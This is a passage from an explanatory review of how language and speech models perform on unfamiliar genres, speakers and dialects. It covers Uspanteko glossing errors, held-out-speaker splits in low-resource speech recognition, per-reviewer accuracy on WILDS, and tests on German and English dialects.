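| Errors on known morphemes | 1,534 (12.9% of them) | 2,593 (20.8% of them) |
| All errors | 1,910 (15.4% of all) | 3,447 (24.9% of all) |

The gap between the two sets is 9.5 points. To find out how much of it comes from unknown morphemes, divide the errors on them by all the morphemes in each set:

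- Stories and histories: 376 / 12,388 = 3.04%
- Anecdotes and advice: 854 / 13,818 = 6.18%

Unknown morphemes account for about 3.1 points, or a third of the gap. The same calculation for known morphemes gives 12.38% and 18.77%, a difference of 6.4 points. So two thirds of the gap would have remained even if the model had labelled every unknown morpheme correctly.

The model mislabelled a smaller share of unknown morphemes in the new genres than in familiar ones. They lowered its accuracy more only because there were more than twice as many. One that Ginn and Palmer discuss is *seboya*, which is probably Spanish *cebolla*, "onion". A new topic could easily bring in words like this.

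It is less obvious why known morphemes became so much harder. The lookup is easier to explain because its input x is a single morpheme. It makes more mistakes if ambiguous morphemes become more common, which changes p(x), or if a morpheme's less usual label becomes more common, which changes p(y|x).

Suppose that in stories, *in* is the prefix E1S ("I" or "my") 90% of the time and the separate pronoun PRON 10% of the time. The lookup always labels it E1S, so it is wrong in 10% of cases. If the pronoun's share rises to 40% in anecdotes, the lookup is wrong in 40%, even though the training data included *in*.

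A linguist would make few of these mistakes, because the rest of the sentence usually shows which *in* it is. Palmer, Moon and Baldridge (2009), in *Evaluating Automation Strategies in Language Documentation*, print a passage where a speaker uses both within a few words. *In* is a pronoun in *in yolow*, roughly "I talk", and a prefix in *inyolj*, "my language". If the input x is the whole sentence instead of one morpheme, the correct labels y for a given sentence can be the same in every genre, and only p(x) changes. Whether a new genre changes p(y|x) therefore depends partly on how much context the input includes.

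The neural model seems to have gained very little from context except some correct guesses about unknown morphemes, although it had the whole sentence as its input and could in principle have avoided many of the lookup's errors. The lookup probably got all the unknown morphemes wrong, since it had nothing to look up. If so, its error rates on known morphemes were about 11% in the familiar genres and 18% in the new ones, slightly better than the neural model's 12.9% and 20.8%. The neural model may have gained so little because about 5,000 sentences are too few for it to learn when each label of an ambiguous morpheme is right.

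Some of the errors could also come from the annotation, and the error counts can't rule this out. The original annotators had different amounts of training, and Palmer and colleagues found that they separated derivational affixes, which turn one word into another like the *-er* in *baker*, in some places but not in others. If the anecdotes and the stories had different annotators, the same sentence might have different correct labels in each group, and no model could predict the difference from the context.

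Ginn and Palmer name unknown morphemes and differences in context as key sources of error. They tried three remedies, which raised accuracy on the final test from 75.5% to 77.5%.

### Genre, speaker or text?

The drop of 9.9 points can't be attributed to genre alone, because the text and usually the speaker changed too. Ginn and Palmer split the stories and histories by sentence, so their model had already trained on other sentences from the same texts. The anecdotes and advice were new texts, mostly by new speakers.

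An earlier split of the same corpus by Palmer and colleagues avoids part of this problem. They kept each text whole, with 21 for training, 5 for development and 6 for testing, and chose the texts to balance the genres. An unfamiliar genre therefore can't explain a model's poor results on this split, at least for the genres with several texts.

In her 2026 slides, Palmer puts the accuracy of the glossing models from that period at about 79%, and that of a lookup at about 77.5%. She does not give the split behind these figures. If it was the split by whole texts, the three lookup scores form a rough sequence:

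| Test sentences for the lookup | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same texts and same genres as in training | 85.0% |
| New texts, familiar genres (if Palmer used this split) | about 77.5% |
| New texts, new genres | 74.2% |

On this reading, new texts and perhaps new speakers would account for about 7.5 of the 10.8 points that the lookup lost, and genre for only about 3. The training sets were different, so this is only weak evidence that the 2023 experiment exaggerates the effect of genre.

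The annotation experiment by Palmer, Moon and Baldridge gives a similar hint. Two linguists labelled clauses either in order, text by text, or in a random selection from all the training texts. The researchers then trained models on these labels and tested them on unseen texts. For the linguist who was new to Uspanteko and worked without suggestions from the software, random selection gave 68.4% accuracy and labelling in order gave 63.3%, although the ordered set contained more morphemes (3,314 compared with 2,911). Random selection gave higher accuracy in three of the four such comparisons. A model seems able to learn more from pieces of many texts than from a few whole texts.

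The 2023 experiment also used few texts from the new genres. The corpus has five glossed personal texts and one advice text, so all 4,256 sentences in those genres came from six texts at most. The advice text is about protecting the environment, so its topic was probably new as well. The unimproved model scored 75.5% on Ginn and Palmer's final test, close to the earlier 74.6%, but the two sets probably contain sentences from the same few texts. The similar scores are therefore weak evidence of how the model would do on other people's anecdotes.

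A better design would hold out whole stories by speakers who do not appear in the training data, and compare the results with those for anecdotes by other new speakers. This would be hard to do well with only 17 speakers. The PolyGloss scores don't help either, because Ginn and colleagues report their main results by language, not by genre.

### Some genres are harder even when they are familiar

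Anecdotes might also be harder to gloss than stories for a model that had trained on anecdotes. Write A(S, P) for the accuracy of a model that trained on stories and histories (S) and was tested on personal anecdotes and advice (P), and likewise for the other combinations. The loss that Ginn and Palmer measured has two parts:

A(S, S) − A(S, P) = [A(S, S) − A(P, P)] + [A(P, P) − A(S, P)]

The difference A(S, S) − A(P, P) measures how much harder P is than S when each model is tested on the genre it trained on. The difference A(P, P) − A(S, P) measures how much accuracy on P drops when the model trains on S instead. Ginn and Palmer never trained a model on anecdotes and advice, so A(P, P) is unknown. If it were 80%, 4.5 of the 9.9 points would come from difficulty and 5.4 from unfamiliarity.

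Genres do differ in difficulty in other tasks. Gessler and Zeldes (2026), in *Worth Their Weights?*, tested current models on discourse parsing, which means dividing a text into units of about one clause and working out how they relate, such as when one unit gives the purpose of another or concedes a point. Part of their data came from GUM, an English corpus with sixteen genres of writing and speech. All sixteen genres were in the training data.

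Written text was still easier than speech for every system except DeepSeek V4 Pro, a very large language model that Gessler and Zeldes prompted with examples and did not train further. DeepSeek produced usable output for only 17 of the 32 test documents in this comparison, so its result is hard to interpret. The difference was small in the first step, dividing the text into units, where Qwen 3.6 27B, a language model that they finetuned, scored 96.2 on writing and 95.4 on speech.

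These results also bear on whether the largest models have seen so much text that they no longer need to generalise. Familiarity with a genre evidently does not replace examples of the task. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and has presumably seen every common genre of English, scored 19.4 on the whole task on GUM. A model with 150 million parameters scored 40.3 after finetuning on GUM's training documents. Part of the difference is due to DeepSeek's badly formed output, which counted as zero for 14 of the 32 documents.

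The scores could also be too high. GUM and its correct analyses are public, and Gessler and Zeldes did not check whether the test documents were in any of the models' pretraining data.

Researchers can separate a genre's unfamiliarity from its difficulty by keeping the test set the same and changing only the training data. *Arabic Sentence Segmentation Across Genres and Punctuation Conditions* (2026) applies this method to finding where Arabic sentences begin and end. The researchers finetuned one version of CAMeLBERT, a model pretrained on Arabic, on all the genres and another on all but one. They then tested both versions on the same sentences from the omitted genre, so differences in difficulty between genres don't affect the comparison.

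The effect of leaving a genre out of the finetuning data varied greatly by genre. Losses were largest for religious texts in three of the test conditions, which differed in punctuation, and for educational texts in another. Poetry had the third-largest losses overall. For Wikipedia, literature and children's texts, leaving the genre out made almost no difference.

The researchers also finetuned the model on the target genre alone. For religious texts, this worked nearly as well as finetuning on all genres. Media texts benefited the most from adding the other genres. On Wikipedia, the model did about equally well whether it was finetuned on all genres, on Wikipedia alone, or on only the other genres.

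There is therefore no typical drop in performance on a new genre, even for one task in one language. Some of the loss could come from having less training data once a genre is removed. CAMeLBERT's pretraining data may also have included texts of the missing genre, so the experiment measures the effect of leaving a genre out of finetuning rather than of a completely new genre.

### Beyond the Wall Street Journal

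English discourse parsing shows how a field can overlook genre. Its two most used data sets both consist of *Wall Street Journal* articles from the same period, as Braud, Zeldes and colleagues (2025) point out in *The DISRPT 2025 Shared Task on Elementary Discourse Unit Segmentation, Connective Detection*. Scores on one of them, RST-DT, rose for years. *Why Can't Discourse Parsing Generalize?* (2023) warns that these rising scores made the parsers seem ready for any kind of text, and people had begun using them to annotate large collections automatically. Earlier studies had already found problems when the parsers processed text other than news.

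Comparing scores on RST-DT and GUM does not isolate the effect of genre, because the two corpora are also annotated differently. In Gessler and Zeldes's experiments, the best score for the whole task was 55.1 on RST-DT and 46.5 on GUM. But RST-DT has 18 kinds of relation and GUM has 32, so a parser has more ways to be wrong on GUM.

GENTLE, a set of test documents in unusual genres, avoids this problem. *What makes an entity salient in discourse?* (2025) describes it as a second test set for GUM, with 26 documents and 17,799 tokens (words and punctuation marks). Its genres include poetry, legal documents and commentary on video-game tournaments. Researchers can train a model on GUM's sixteen genres and test it on GENTLE without changing the annotation scheme. But with so few documents, one odd text can greatly change the score for its genre.

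*GENTLE* (2023), the paper that introduced the set, reviews earlier work on several tasks and concludes that systems tend to do worse on genres missing from their training data. One of these tasks is coreference resolution, working out which expressions refer to the same person or thing. Earlier researchers had noticed that coreference models relied heavily on particular words, and that the usual training and test sets shared much of their vocabulary. A model might learn from news that "the chancellor" and "Merkel" go together, and get the same pair right in the test without having learned how reference works. The random split of Uspanteko stories has the same weakness.

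Genre also affects how often each label applies. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *DeDisCo at the DISRPT 2025 Shared Task* that the relation between a question and its answer occurs almost only in dialogue. A parser trained on newspaper articles will have seen few examples of this relation, but it will meet many in an interview. Some of these cases may be easy, since a question mark is a good clue, but the parser may have had little reason to learn that clue.

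The hardest genre for a model can depend on how performance is measured. *GUM-SAGE* (2025) tested whether large language models could judge how central each person or thing is to a text. The models ranked them well in interviews, news and textbooks, and less well in conversations and vlogs. But the models' scores were closer to human scores in conversations and vlogs than in the other three genres.

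A model can rank worse in one genre than in another and still make smaller errors there, as these invented scores from 0 to 5 show. In a conversation, four people have human scores of 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the model gives them 1, 1, 0 and 0. This reverses the ranking, but each score is off by only 1. In a news article, the human scores are 0, 1, 3 and 5 and the model's are 2, 3, 4 and 5. Two of the model's scores are off by 2, even though its ranking is perfect. Conversations probably have a narrower range of scores, so large errors are less likely.

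### The training genre matters too

A model can transfer well from one genre to another but badly in the opposite direction. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) examines detectors, which are programs that try to tell whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Detectors trained on academic abstracts were right on as few as 57% of news articles, when guessing would give 50% if the two kinds of text were equally common. Detectors trained on reviews or on answers to questions did better on news.

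The paper connects this with the passive voice, which is more common in abstracts, though the correlation was only moderate. A detector may have learned a pattern that separates human from machine writing in abstracts but not elsewhere. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compared the grammatical features of texts by people and by seven openly available models, and found that the models came closer to human writing in some types of text than in others. So when a detector is applied to a new genre, both the human texts and the way machine texts differ from them may change.

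*ALHD* (2025) tested detectors on the same task in Arabic, using texts from several sources. Simple classifiers scored 0.894 on all the data but only 0.546 on texts from two of the sources, SANAD and ANAD. Those two contain very long texts, while others consist of short tweets, and some of the data are in Modern Standard Arabic and some in dialects. The low score on SANAD and ANAD could therefore be due to genre, length, dialect or all of them.

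Authorship verification, the task of deciding whether the same author wrote two texts, comes closer to isolating genre because it can compare one person's writing across genres. In one of the data sets in *When Writing Style Drifts* (2026), a pair may consist of a news article and a tweet. If one journalist wrote both, the differences between them can't come from a change of author, although the topic may still differ.

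In the paper's tests, Gemma, a language model, and a simpler classifier both did substantially worse when they had to transfer across genres. Pairs of a review and a forum post were consistently easier than pairs that included a story. Training Gemma on a mixture of genres gave better results on each kind of pair than training it on that kind alone. But in a more controlled comparison with much smaller training sets, every model did worse across genres, which the researchers attribute mainly to the loss of training data.

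## What happens when a model meets a new speaker?

In the Uspanteko experiment, nearly all the texts in the new genres also came from new speakers. Speech researchers often test the effect of new speakers directly by leaving some speakers' recordings out of the training data.

### How people differ

Besides a different voice and way of talking, a new speaker often brings a new room, microphone and background noise.

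Wormald and Harrington (2026), in *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition*, looked at what makes one voice harder to transcribe than another. They used CrisperWhisper, a variant of OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, to transcribe five minutes of conversation from each of thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester. The recording conditions were good, with all the men wearing neck microphones in a quiet room. The average word error rate was 9.88%. Nine of the men had error rates between 6% and 8.5%, but the lowest rate was 3.06% and the highest was 32.39%.

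Matthew's transcript was the worst. He spoke quickly (6.0 syllables per second), often repeated words or broke them off, and pronounced words so loosely that many sounds were weak or missing. Speed alone didn't explain the errors, because Nihal, who had the best transcript, spoke nearly as fast (5.7 syllables per second). But Nihal spoke very clearly and seldom broke off a word.

Hesitation alone didn't explain a high error count. Adeep hesitated more than anyone else, but his error count was about average. He hesitated mostly with "uh" and "um", which CrisperWhisper transcribed correctly 93% of the time. For words that a speaker repeated or broke off, its accuracy was 30% to 56%. Wormald and Harrington conclude that a combination of features explains the extreme cases but can't reliably predict how well a recogniser will do on a given voice. They attribute the errors of another man, Jake,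 largely to his Bradford accent, which he shares with many other people.

Writers differ in how they judge things as well as in their words and topics. Two customers may both write "works fine, arrived on time", yet one gives the product four stars and the other five.

### Why researchers hold speakers out

When recordings are split randomly into training and test sets, a recogniser may do well partly because it has learned the test speakers' voices. To avoid this, researchers use a *held-out speaker* design, which keeps all of a test speaker's recordings out of training.

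A speech recogniser can make many more errors on speakers who weren't in its training data. Matsuura, Ueno and colleagues (2020), in *Speech Corpus of Ainu Folklore and End-to-end Speech Recognition for Ainu Language*, built a recogniser for Ainu, a critically endangered language of Japan. It got about 80% of words right for speakers in its training data and about 60% for new speakers, so the error rate roughly doubled.

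The Ainu corpus had only eight speakers, and more than half of the recordings came from one of them. *Generative Adversarial Training Data Adaptation for Very Low-resource Automatic Speech Recognition* (2020) calls this the speaker sparsity problem and gives other examples, such as a Griko corpus with nine speakers and a Mboshi corpus with three. *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (2023), which introduced Meta's multilingual recogniser MMS, notes that its recordings for a language often contain a single speaker, making it hard to measure how well a model generalises.

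When a corpus has three speakers, holding one out removes a large part of the training data. The result may also depend heavily on which speaker is held out.

### Ten ways to split a small corpus

Liu, Spence and Prud'hommeaux (2022), in *Investigating data partitioning strategies for crosslinguistic low-resource ASR evaluation*, measured how much that choice matters. They used recordings of Fongbe, Wolof, Swahili, Iban and an endangered North American language they call Language H. For every split, they trained the same kind of automatic speech recognition (ASR) model, a neural network with six layers of 1,024 units.

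The researchers held out each speaker in turn for testing and trained on all the others. The Swahili corpus didn't identify its speakers and Language H had only one, so for these they held out one recording session at a time. They then made an equal number of random splits, with about 80% of the audio for training and 20% for testing. The table gives word error rates in percent. "Range" is the gap in percentage points between the best and worst result.

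| Data | Held out in turn | Average, held out | Average, random | Range, held out | Range, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fongbe | 27 speakers | 32.55 | 31.99 | 54.74 | 4.90 |
| Wolof | 18 speakers | 28.91 | 28.43 | 19.74 | 1.20 |
| Iban | 23 speakers | 16.92 | 14.35 | 12.71 | 2.19 |
| Swahili | 36 sessions | 26.31 | 25.83 | 17.59 | 2.09 |
| Language H, carefully checked transcripts | 17 sessions | 55.73 | 55.27 | 31.82 | 5.44 |
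| Language H, rougher transcripts | 34 sessions | 51.65 | 52.85 | 25.25 | 4.63 |

Error rates for Fongbe varied widely depending on which speaker was held out, so a test on only one speaker would have been unreliable. Averaged over all held-out speakers or sessions, though, the error rate was within 1.2 points of the average over random splits in every case except Iban, where it was 2.57 points higher, which is about 18% more errors.

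Some of the range in error rates for individual speakers comes from small test sets, because chance has more effect on a short recording. In Fongbe, the average speaker had about 16 minutes of audio, while a random test set had 86 minutes. The standard deviation of the error rate, a measure of its spread, was 1.05 points across random splits. If chance were the only cause, the standard deviation should be inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of audio, which gives about 1.05 × √(86/16) = 2.4 points for single speakers. The actual figure was 12.99 points, so most of the spread reflects real differences between the speakers or their recordings.

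Error rates can vary for reasons other than the speaker's voice. All the Language H recordings feature the same elderly woman, yet the error rate differed by more than 25 points between sessions. She told traditional stories, personal anecdotes and oral history, so the sessions probably differed in genre as well as in sound quality. Some sessions were also very short.

Liu and colleagues looked for features of the recordings that could explain the errors. An utterance's length relative to the training average had a significant effect in five of the six data sets, and its loudness had a significant effect in four. Louder utterances had more errors in two of those four and fewer in the other two.

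The remaining splits were meant to be difficult. For six of them, the researchers put the utterances with the highest value of some feature, such as pitch or number of words, into the test set. For another, they made the words in the training and test sets as different as possible. Most of these splits gave results similar to random ones. However, choosing the utterances with the highest perplexity raised the error rate from 25.83% to 45.98% in Swahili and from 14.35% to 27.02% in Iban, so the content of an utterance can evidently matter as much as the speaker.

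### Why were the averages so similar?

The experiment favoured the held-out speakers in several ways, so an unfamiliar voice may do harm that the average results don't show. For example, when the researchers held out one of 27 Fongbe speakers, they could train on about 96% of the audio, compared with 80% in a random split. The extra data may have compensated for some of the harm.

For Fongbe, Wolof and Iban, the software also adjusted the sound features separately for each speaker, which reduces the differences between voices before the network processes them. The part of the system that predicts likely words learned only from separate written texts, so unlike many newer recognisers, it couldn't learn a speaker's favourite phrases from the training recordings.

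A fairer comparison would divide the speakers into five groups and hold out one group at a time. Each model would then train on about 80% of the data, as in a random split, but would still be tested on speakers absent from its training data. This would take five training runs instead of 27.

### The average speaker and the next speaker

Liu and colleagues conclude that random splits give more reliable estimates than held-out speakers when data are scarce. Random splits are a good way to estimate how well a method does on average, but they don't show how badly the recogniser might do for the next person who uses it, which is what matters to that person.

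Suppose recogniser A has a word error rate of 20% for each of ten speakers, while recogniser B has 10% for nine of them and 80% for the tenth. B has the better average, 17%. If all ten speakers contribute equally and their error rates are the same whether or not they were in training, nearly every random split will give B a score of about 17%. The scores are similar because each split mixes the same ten people, so their similarity is no evidence that B works equally well for everyone.

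Random splits can also make the average look too certain. The 27 random splits of Fongbe all used the same 27 people. If those people are a random sample of Fongbe speakers, the standard error of the average is 12.99/√27, or 2.5 points. This is more than twice the spread between the random splits, because it accounts for how much the average would change with a different 27 people.

The strongest argument here is against testing on a single held-out speaker. One speaker chosen at random gives a poor estimate of average performance and no information about how much performance varies between speakers. The ranking of models can even reverse from one single split to another. *Seeds Before Objectives* (2026) compares two studies of Garhwali, a language of northern India. In one, the pretrained model XLS-R had a word error rate of 65.0% and another model, HuBERT, had 51.5%. In the other, XLS-R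 had 50.2% and HuBERT 60.9%. The studies used different splits, but also different rules for when to stop training, so the split may not be the main cause of the reversal.

Some users apply a model to speakers who are already in its training data. Liang and Levow (2025), in *Breaking the Transcription Bottleneck*, finetuned recognisers for five fieldwork languages and deliberately held out no speakers. Citing Liu and colleagues, they argue that field linguists usually work with a few familiar people and care most about consistent results for them. Ibaraki and Chiang (2026), in *Error Rate is Not Enough*, let speakers overlap between training and test data in four small corpora for a similar reason.

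Testing a model on speakers it was trained on makes sense if the linguist only wants to transcribe more recordings of the same people. But a random split of utterances is still too easy a test, because it puts parts of the same conversation in both the training and test sets. Mahmudi, Dang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Easper* that fieldworkers transcribe a whole interview or folktale at a time, not random utterances from different days. Holding out whole sessions would match this work better, and the results for Language H suggest that holding out only one is not enough.

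Other researchers allow some speaker overlap to keep more training data. *Scaling Conversational Hungarian ASR* (2026) keeps the main speaker of each recorded dialogue in only one of the training, validation and test sets, but lets interviewers and conversation partners appear in several. The resulting corpus is larger, but its test set includes some voices that are also in the training set.

### Reporting the worst cases

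Researchers who want to know how well a model will handle a new speaker need results for individual speakers. They can, for example, report the gap between the speakers with the best and worst results, as Liu and colleagues did. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of bias in speech software, describes a similar measure for groups, the maximal performance gap, which is the difference between the groups with the best and worst results.

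A new speaker may have a higher error rate than anyone tested so far. If she comes from the same population as the n speakers already tested, and no error rates tie, the chance of this is 1/(n + 1). With the 27 Fongbe speakers, that is about 4%. With three speakers, as in the Mboshi corpus, it is 25%, so the highest error rate among them would be a poor guide to how high error rates could go.

The gap between the best and worst speakers' error rates also tends to grow as researchers test more people, so it is unfair to compare this gap across corpora with different numbers of speakers. A percentile, such as the 90th, which is the error rate that one speaker in ten exceeds, avoids this problem. But a percentile too needs a fair number of speakers, which many endangered-language corpora don't have.

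A test set designed to be hard can still leave out the speakers who are hardest to recognise. LibriSpeech, a standard collection of English audiobook recordings, has an easier test set and a harder one. According to *Quantizing Whisper-small* (2025), LibriSpeech's creators ranked the speakers by an older recogniser's word error rate and drew the harder test set from the third quartile. Both test sets therefore exclude the quarter of speakers with the highest error rates.

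An average can also make a model look worse than it is for most speakers. In *In-Context Learning Boosts Speech Recognition via Human-like Adaptation to Speakers*, Roll, Graham and colleagues (2025) tested Phi-4 Multimodal, a language model that accepts audio, on English read aloud by seven native speakers of Spanish. The average word error rate was 12.7%, which describes none of the speakers well, because one had 63.9% and the other six averaged about 4.2%.

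### Large pretrained recognisers

Liu and colleagues used a recogniser that is small and old-fashioned by today's standards. Current recognisers are trained on many thousands of voices before finetuning, so a new speaker might be less of a problem for them.

The best evidence on average performance comes from Diack, Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *WAXAL*, a large collection of African speech. They originally split the recordings for thirteen languages randomly by utterance, then made new splits in which no speaker appeared in both the training and test data. They finetuned three pretrained models on each version.

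| Model | Word error rate, speakers overlap | Word error rate, new speakers | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n | 41.5% | 44.7% | 3.2 |
| Whisper | 46.1% | 48.1% | 2.0 |
| MMS | 39.9% | 42.0% | 2.1 |

The number of errors rose by only 4% to 8%, compared with roughly 100% in Ainu. The test utterances also changed, so these small differences aren't purely due to the speakers. But each of the thirteen languages had recordings from 165 to 240 speakers, so the training data probably already included voices similar to the new ones.

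Pretraining doesn't seem to be enough for a model to handle new speakers when the finetuning data come from one person. In *How I Built ASR for Endangered Languages with a Spoken Dictionary*, Bartley and Ragni (2025) finetuned Whisper on 39 hours of a single speaker reading Cornish, a language with about 600 speakers. The model's word error rate was 7.72% on similar readings and 72.55% on an interview. Bartley and Ragni suspect that the single training speaker was the main cause. However, the interview was spontaneous speech rather than reading, and it lasted only five minutes, so the effect of the voice alone remains unclear.

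They found more evidence in experiments on Manx, another endangered Celtic language, where they trained an older type of recogniser on 102 minutes of speech from either one speaker or more than ten.

| Manx test set | One training speaker | More than ten training speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Careful speech for learners | 79.37% | 34.94% |
| Religious readings | 87.48% | 37.89% |
| Interviews | 97.79% | 59.31% |

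Training on only 16 minutes from the single speaker gave slightly lower error rates than training on 102 minutes, so more of the same voice didn't help. But the speech from many people also covered the same three kinds of material as the tests, while the single speaker read literature, so the differences in the table are larger than the benefit of extra voices alone. A recogniser trained on 102 minutes of short dictionary recordings from more than ten people also beat the single-speaker one on all three tests, though by much less on the readings and interviews.

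Despite these averages, a model can still do very badly on an individual speaker. Matthew's error rate of over 32% came from a recent variant of Whisper. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) studies people with dysarthria, a condition that weakens control of the muscles used in speech. It reports that individuals' error rates could be far from the average for people with equally severe dysarthria. Weighting speakers equally instead of utterances changed the averages for severe dysarthria by less than about 1.6 points.

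### Hard or merely unfamiliar?

Speakers, like genres, can be difficult even when they are familiar. Matthew might be hard to transcribe even for a model that had trained on hours of his speech. Liu and colleagues had the data to check for this in three languages, since their random splits put most speakers in both the training and test sets, but they report those results only as averages across all speakers.

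*Personalized Korean Lipreading as Visual Speech Recognition* (2026) suggests that some people are inherently hard for models to lipread. It tested models on silent video of 106 people who were absent from the training data. The character error rate, which is like the word error rate but counts characters, ranged from 1.0% to 52.2% across speakers, with an average of 14.65% and a median of 7.3%. The speakers ranked in almost the same order of difficulty for two of the models, and nine of the ten hardest people for one were among the ten hardest for the other.

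The hardest people to lip-read were mostly professional speakers, for whom the error rate was 31.26%, compared with 6.17% for ordinary people. Part of this gap came from what they said. Spontaneous speech added 12.7 points to the error rate, and sentences whose text was absent from the training data added another 7 to 9. When the wording was comparable, the error rate was still 8.5 to 10.5 points higher for professionals reading a script. These figures are for lip-reading, but a speech corpus where many people read the same sentences could have the same problem, because the test sentences would still appear in the training data even if the test speakers did not.

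### New authors

Tests on unseen authors work the same way. The best-known example is in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for distribution shift. A model predicts the star rating, from one to five, of Amazon product reviews, and none of the people who wrote the test reviews wrote any of the training reviews.

The average accuracy was 71.9%, but for the reviewer at the 10th percentile it was only 53.8%. Some variation is inevitable, because a model with the same underlying accuracy for everyone would still be luckier with some reviewers than others. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), which returned to this test, counts 100,050 test reviews by 1,334 people, or 75 each. For 75 reviews, the standard deviation due to luck is

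√(0.719 × 0.281 / 75) ≈ 0.052

or 5.2 points. The 10th percentile of a normal distribution is 1.28 standard deviations below the average, so luck alone would put it at about 65%. *WILDS* gives 65.4%. The real figure was more than 11 points lower, so the model was much worse for some reviewers than chance can explain.

The later paper attributes part of the problem to differences in how people rate. A model predicted a review's star rating more accurately, both on average and at the 10th percentile, when it was also given 20 other reviews by the same person without their star ratings. This suggests that a person's writing style contains clues to how generously they rate.

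On other tasks, new authors seem to make little difference on average. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) describes a program that looks for signs of anxiety in social media posts. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are right with the share of real cases it finds, was about 90% when authors could appear in both training and test data, and 89.34% when they couldn't. Like the random-split scores for speech, this is an average over posts, so it would look much the same if the program failed badly for a few people.

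## What happens when a model meets a new dialect?

Speakers share some habits with a whole community. Jake in Wormald and Harrington's study, for example, has a Bradford accent. An accent covers only pronunciation, but a dialect can also have words and grammar that are unfamiliar to a model.

The evidence on dialects comes from larger languages than Uspanteko. Most of these have a standard variety, which makes up most of a model's training data, and researchers measure how much worse the model does on other varieties. A small language may have no standard variety, so a model for it will learn whichever dialect the linguists happened to record.

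### One sentence in two kinds of German

In *Standard-to-Dialect Transfer Trends Differ across Text and Speech*, Blaschke, Winkler and Plank (2025) trained models on Standard German and tested them on Bavarian and Swiss German. One of their sentences means "Remind me to call Stephanie on Tuesday".

| | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | remind | me | the | Stephanie | on | Tuesday | to call |
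| Standard German | Erinnere | mich | | Stephanie | am | Dienstag | anzurufen |
| Bavarian | Erinner | mi | d | Stephanie | am | Dienstag | ozumruafa |

Most of the differences are in sound, which Bavarians reflect in their spelling by writing *mi* for *mich* and *ruaf* for the *ruf* in the verb. Word form also differs in the command *Erinner*, which has no final *-e* in Bavarian. The only difference in syntax is the article *d*, which Bavarian puts before Stephanie's name.

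Unfamiliar spelling is a problem for text models because they break words into fragments, called *tokens*, that are common in their training data. The standard German *anzurufen* ("to phone") probably breaks into useful tokens, but the Bavarian *ozumruafa* may break into tokens unrelated to phoning. Bavarian also has no official spelling, so the next writer may spell the word differently. If a virtual assistant recognises only "Stephanie" and "Tuesday" in a request about phoning Stephanie on Tuesday, it might put a meeting in the calendar instead.

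This sentence uses the same vocabulary in both varieties, but in another example, about services "that we use today", Standard German has *nutzen* for "use" and the Lucerne dialect has *bruched*. *Bruched* looks like Standard German *brauchen*, which usually means "need", so a model could easily misread it. Similar mistakes can happen between varieties of English. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a British customer who orders "red pants" and wants underwear, but a shopping assistant that assumes American English will buy trousers.

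Rules about sounds are little help with words a model has never learned. In *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect* (2026), researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, to define words from the Mainz dialect. Even with a summary of how Mainz words correspond to Standard German ones, the model got only 8.37% of the definitions right.

Dialect differences in grammar can raise a speech recogniser's error rate more than differences in pronunciation. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, ran five recognisers on 10,036 utterances from interviews with 223 African American speakers. Speakers often simplify the consonants at the end of a word, so that *test* becomes *tes'*, and they can leave out *is* or *are*, as in *She happy*. Recognisers were less likely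 to get a word right when its final consonants were simplified, but this raised the error rate for the whole utterance by at most about 3 percentage points. A missing *is* or *are* was associated with a rise of 9.7 to 13.6 points. In utterances with both features, the two effects seemed to simply add together, although the data could not rule out a moderate interaction.

The scoring may account for part of the larger figure. If a speaker says "she happy" and the recogniser writes "she is happy", the meaning is intact, but one extra word in a two-word utterance gives a word error rate of 50%. Blaschke and colleagues cite studies in which Whisper made similar changes, replacing regional German constructions with ones more usual in writing. Mojarad and Tang also compared different natural utterances, not two versions of the same one, so the utterances without *is* may have contained more of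 other dialect features too.

### From tweets to 281 varieties

In 2016, Blodgett and colleagues found that standard language-processing tools did worse on African American English on Twitter, and that language identifiers were more likely to classify it as something other than English. The same mistake still occurs in speech. According to *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition* (2026), Whisper identified Midwestern American speech as English every time, but Malaysian-accented English only 61.4% of the time.

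Two later projects greatly increased the number of varieties that researchers could test. Multi-VALUE, by Ziems and colleagues, is a program that rewrites standard American text into 50 varieties of English. Its rules come from eWAVE, a database in which linguists recorded 235 grammatical features across 77 varieties. DialectBench, which Faisal and colleagues published in 2024, covers ten tasks and 281 varieties of many languages.

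VALUE, an earlier test set from Ziems's group, uses such rules to turn the GLUE language-understanding tests into an African American English version. *DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag and colleagues, 2026) reports GLUE and VALUE scores for three small open models before any dialect training. Qwen3-8B fell from 68.4% on GLUE to 56.1% on VALUE, Gemma 3 4B from 62.8% to 52.8%, and Llama 3.1 8B from 52.9% to 43.2%. These losses are large, but whether real African American English writing would cause them depends on how realistic the rules are.

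### Four ways to build a dialect test

| Method | What it controls | What it can distort |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting natural speech or text | very little | dialect gets mixed up with topic, speaker and recording quality |
| Asking speakers to translate | content and correct answer | the wording may be stiff or exaggerated, and the meaning may shift |
| Applying rules | content, and exactly which features change | sentences may have too many features at once and little dialect vocabulary |
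| Asking a language model to rewrite | content, if someone checks it | the model's own mistakes and stereotypes get into the test |

Natural speech is the only material certain to represent how people talk, but recordings of two dialects usually contain different people saying different things. To avoid this in a new set of spoken requests, Blaschke and colleagues hired a native speaker of both Standard German and Bavarian to translate the requests and read out both versions. The two versions therefore had the same voice, recording conditions and content, and differed only in variety. The drawback is that the test has only one speaker, who is reading aloud.

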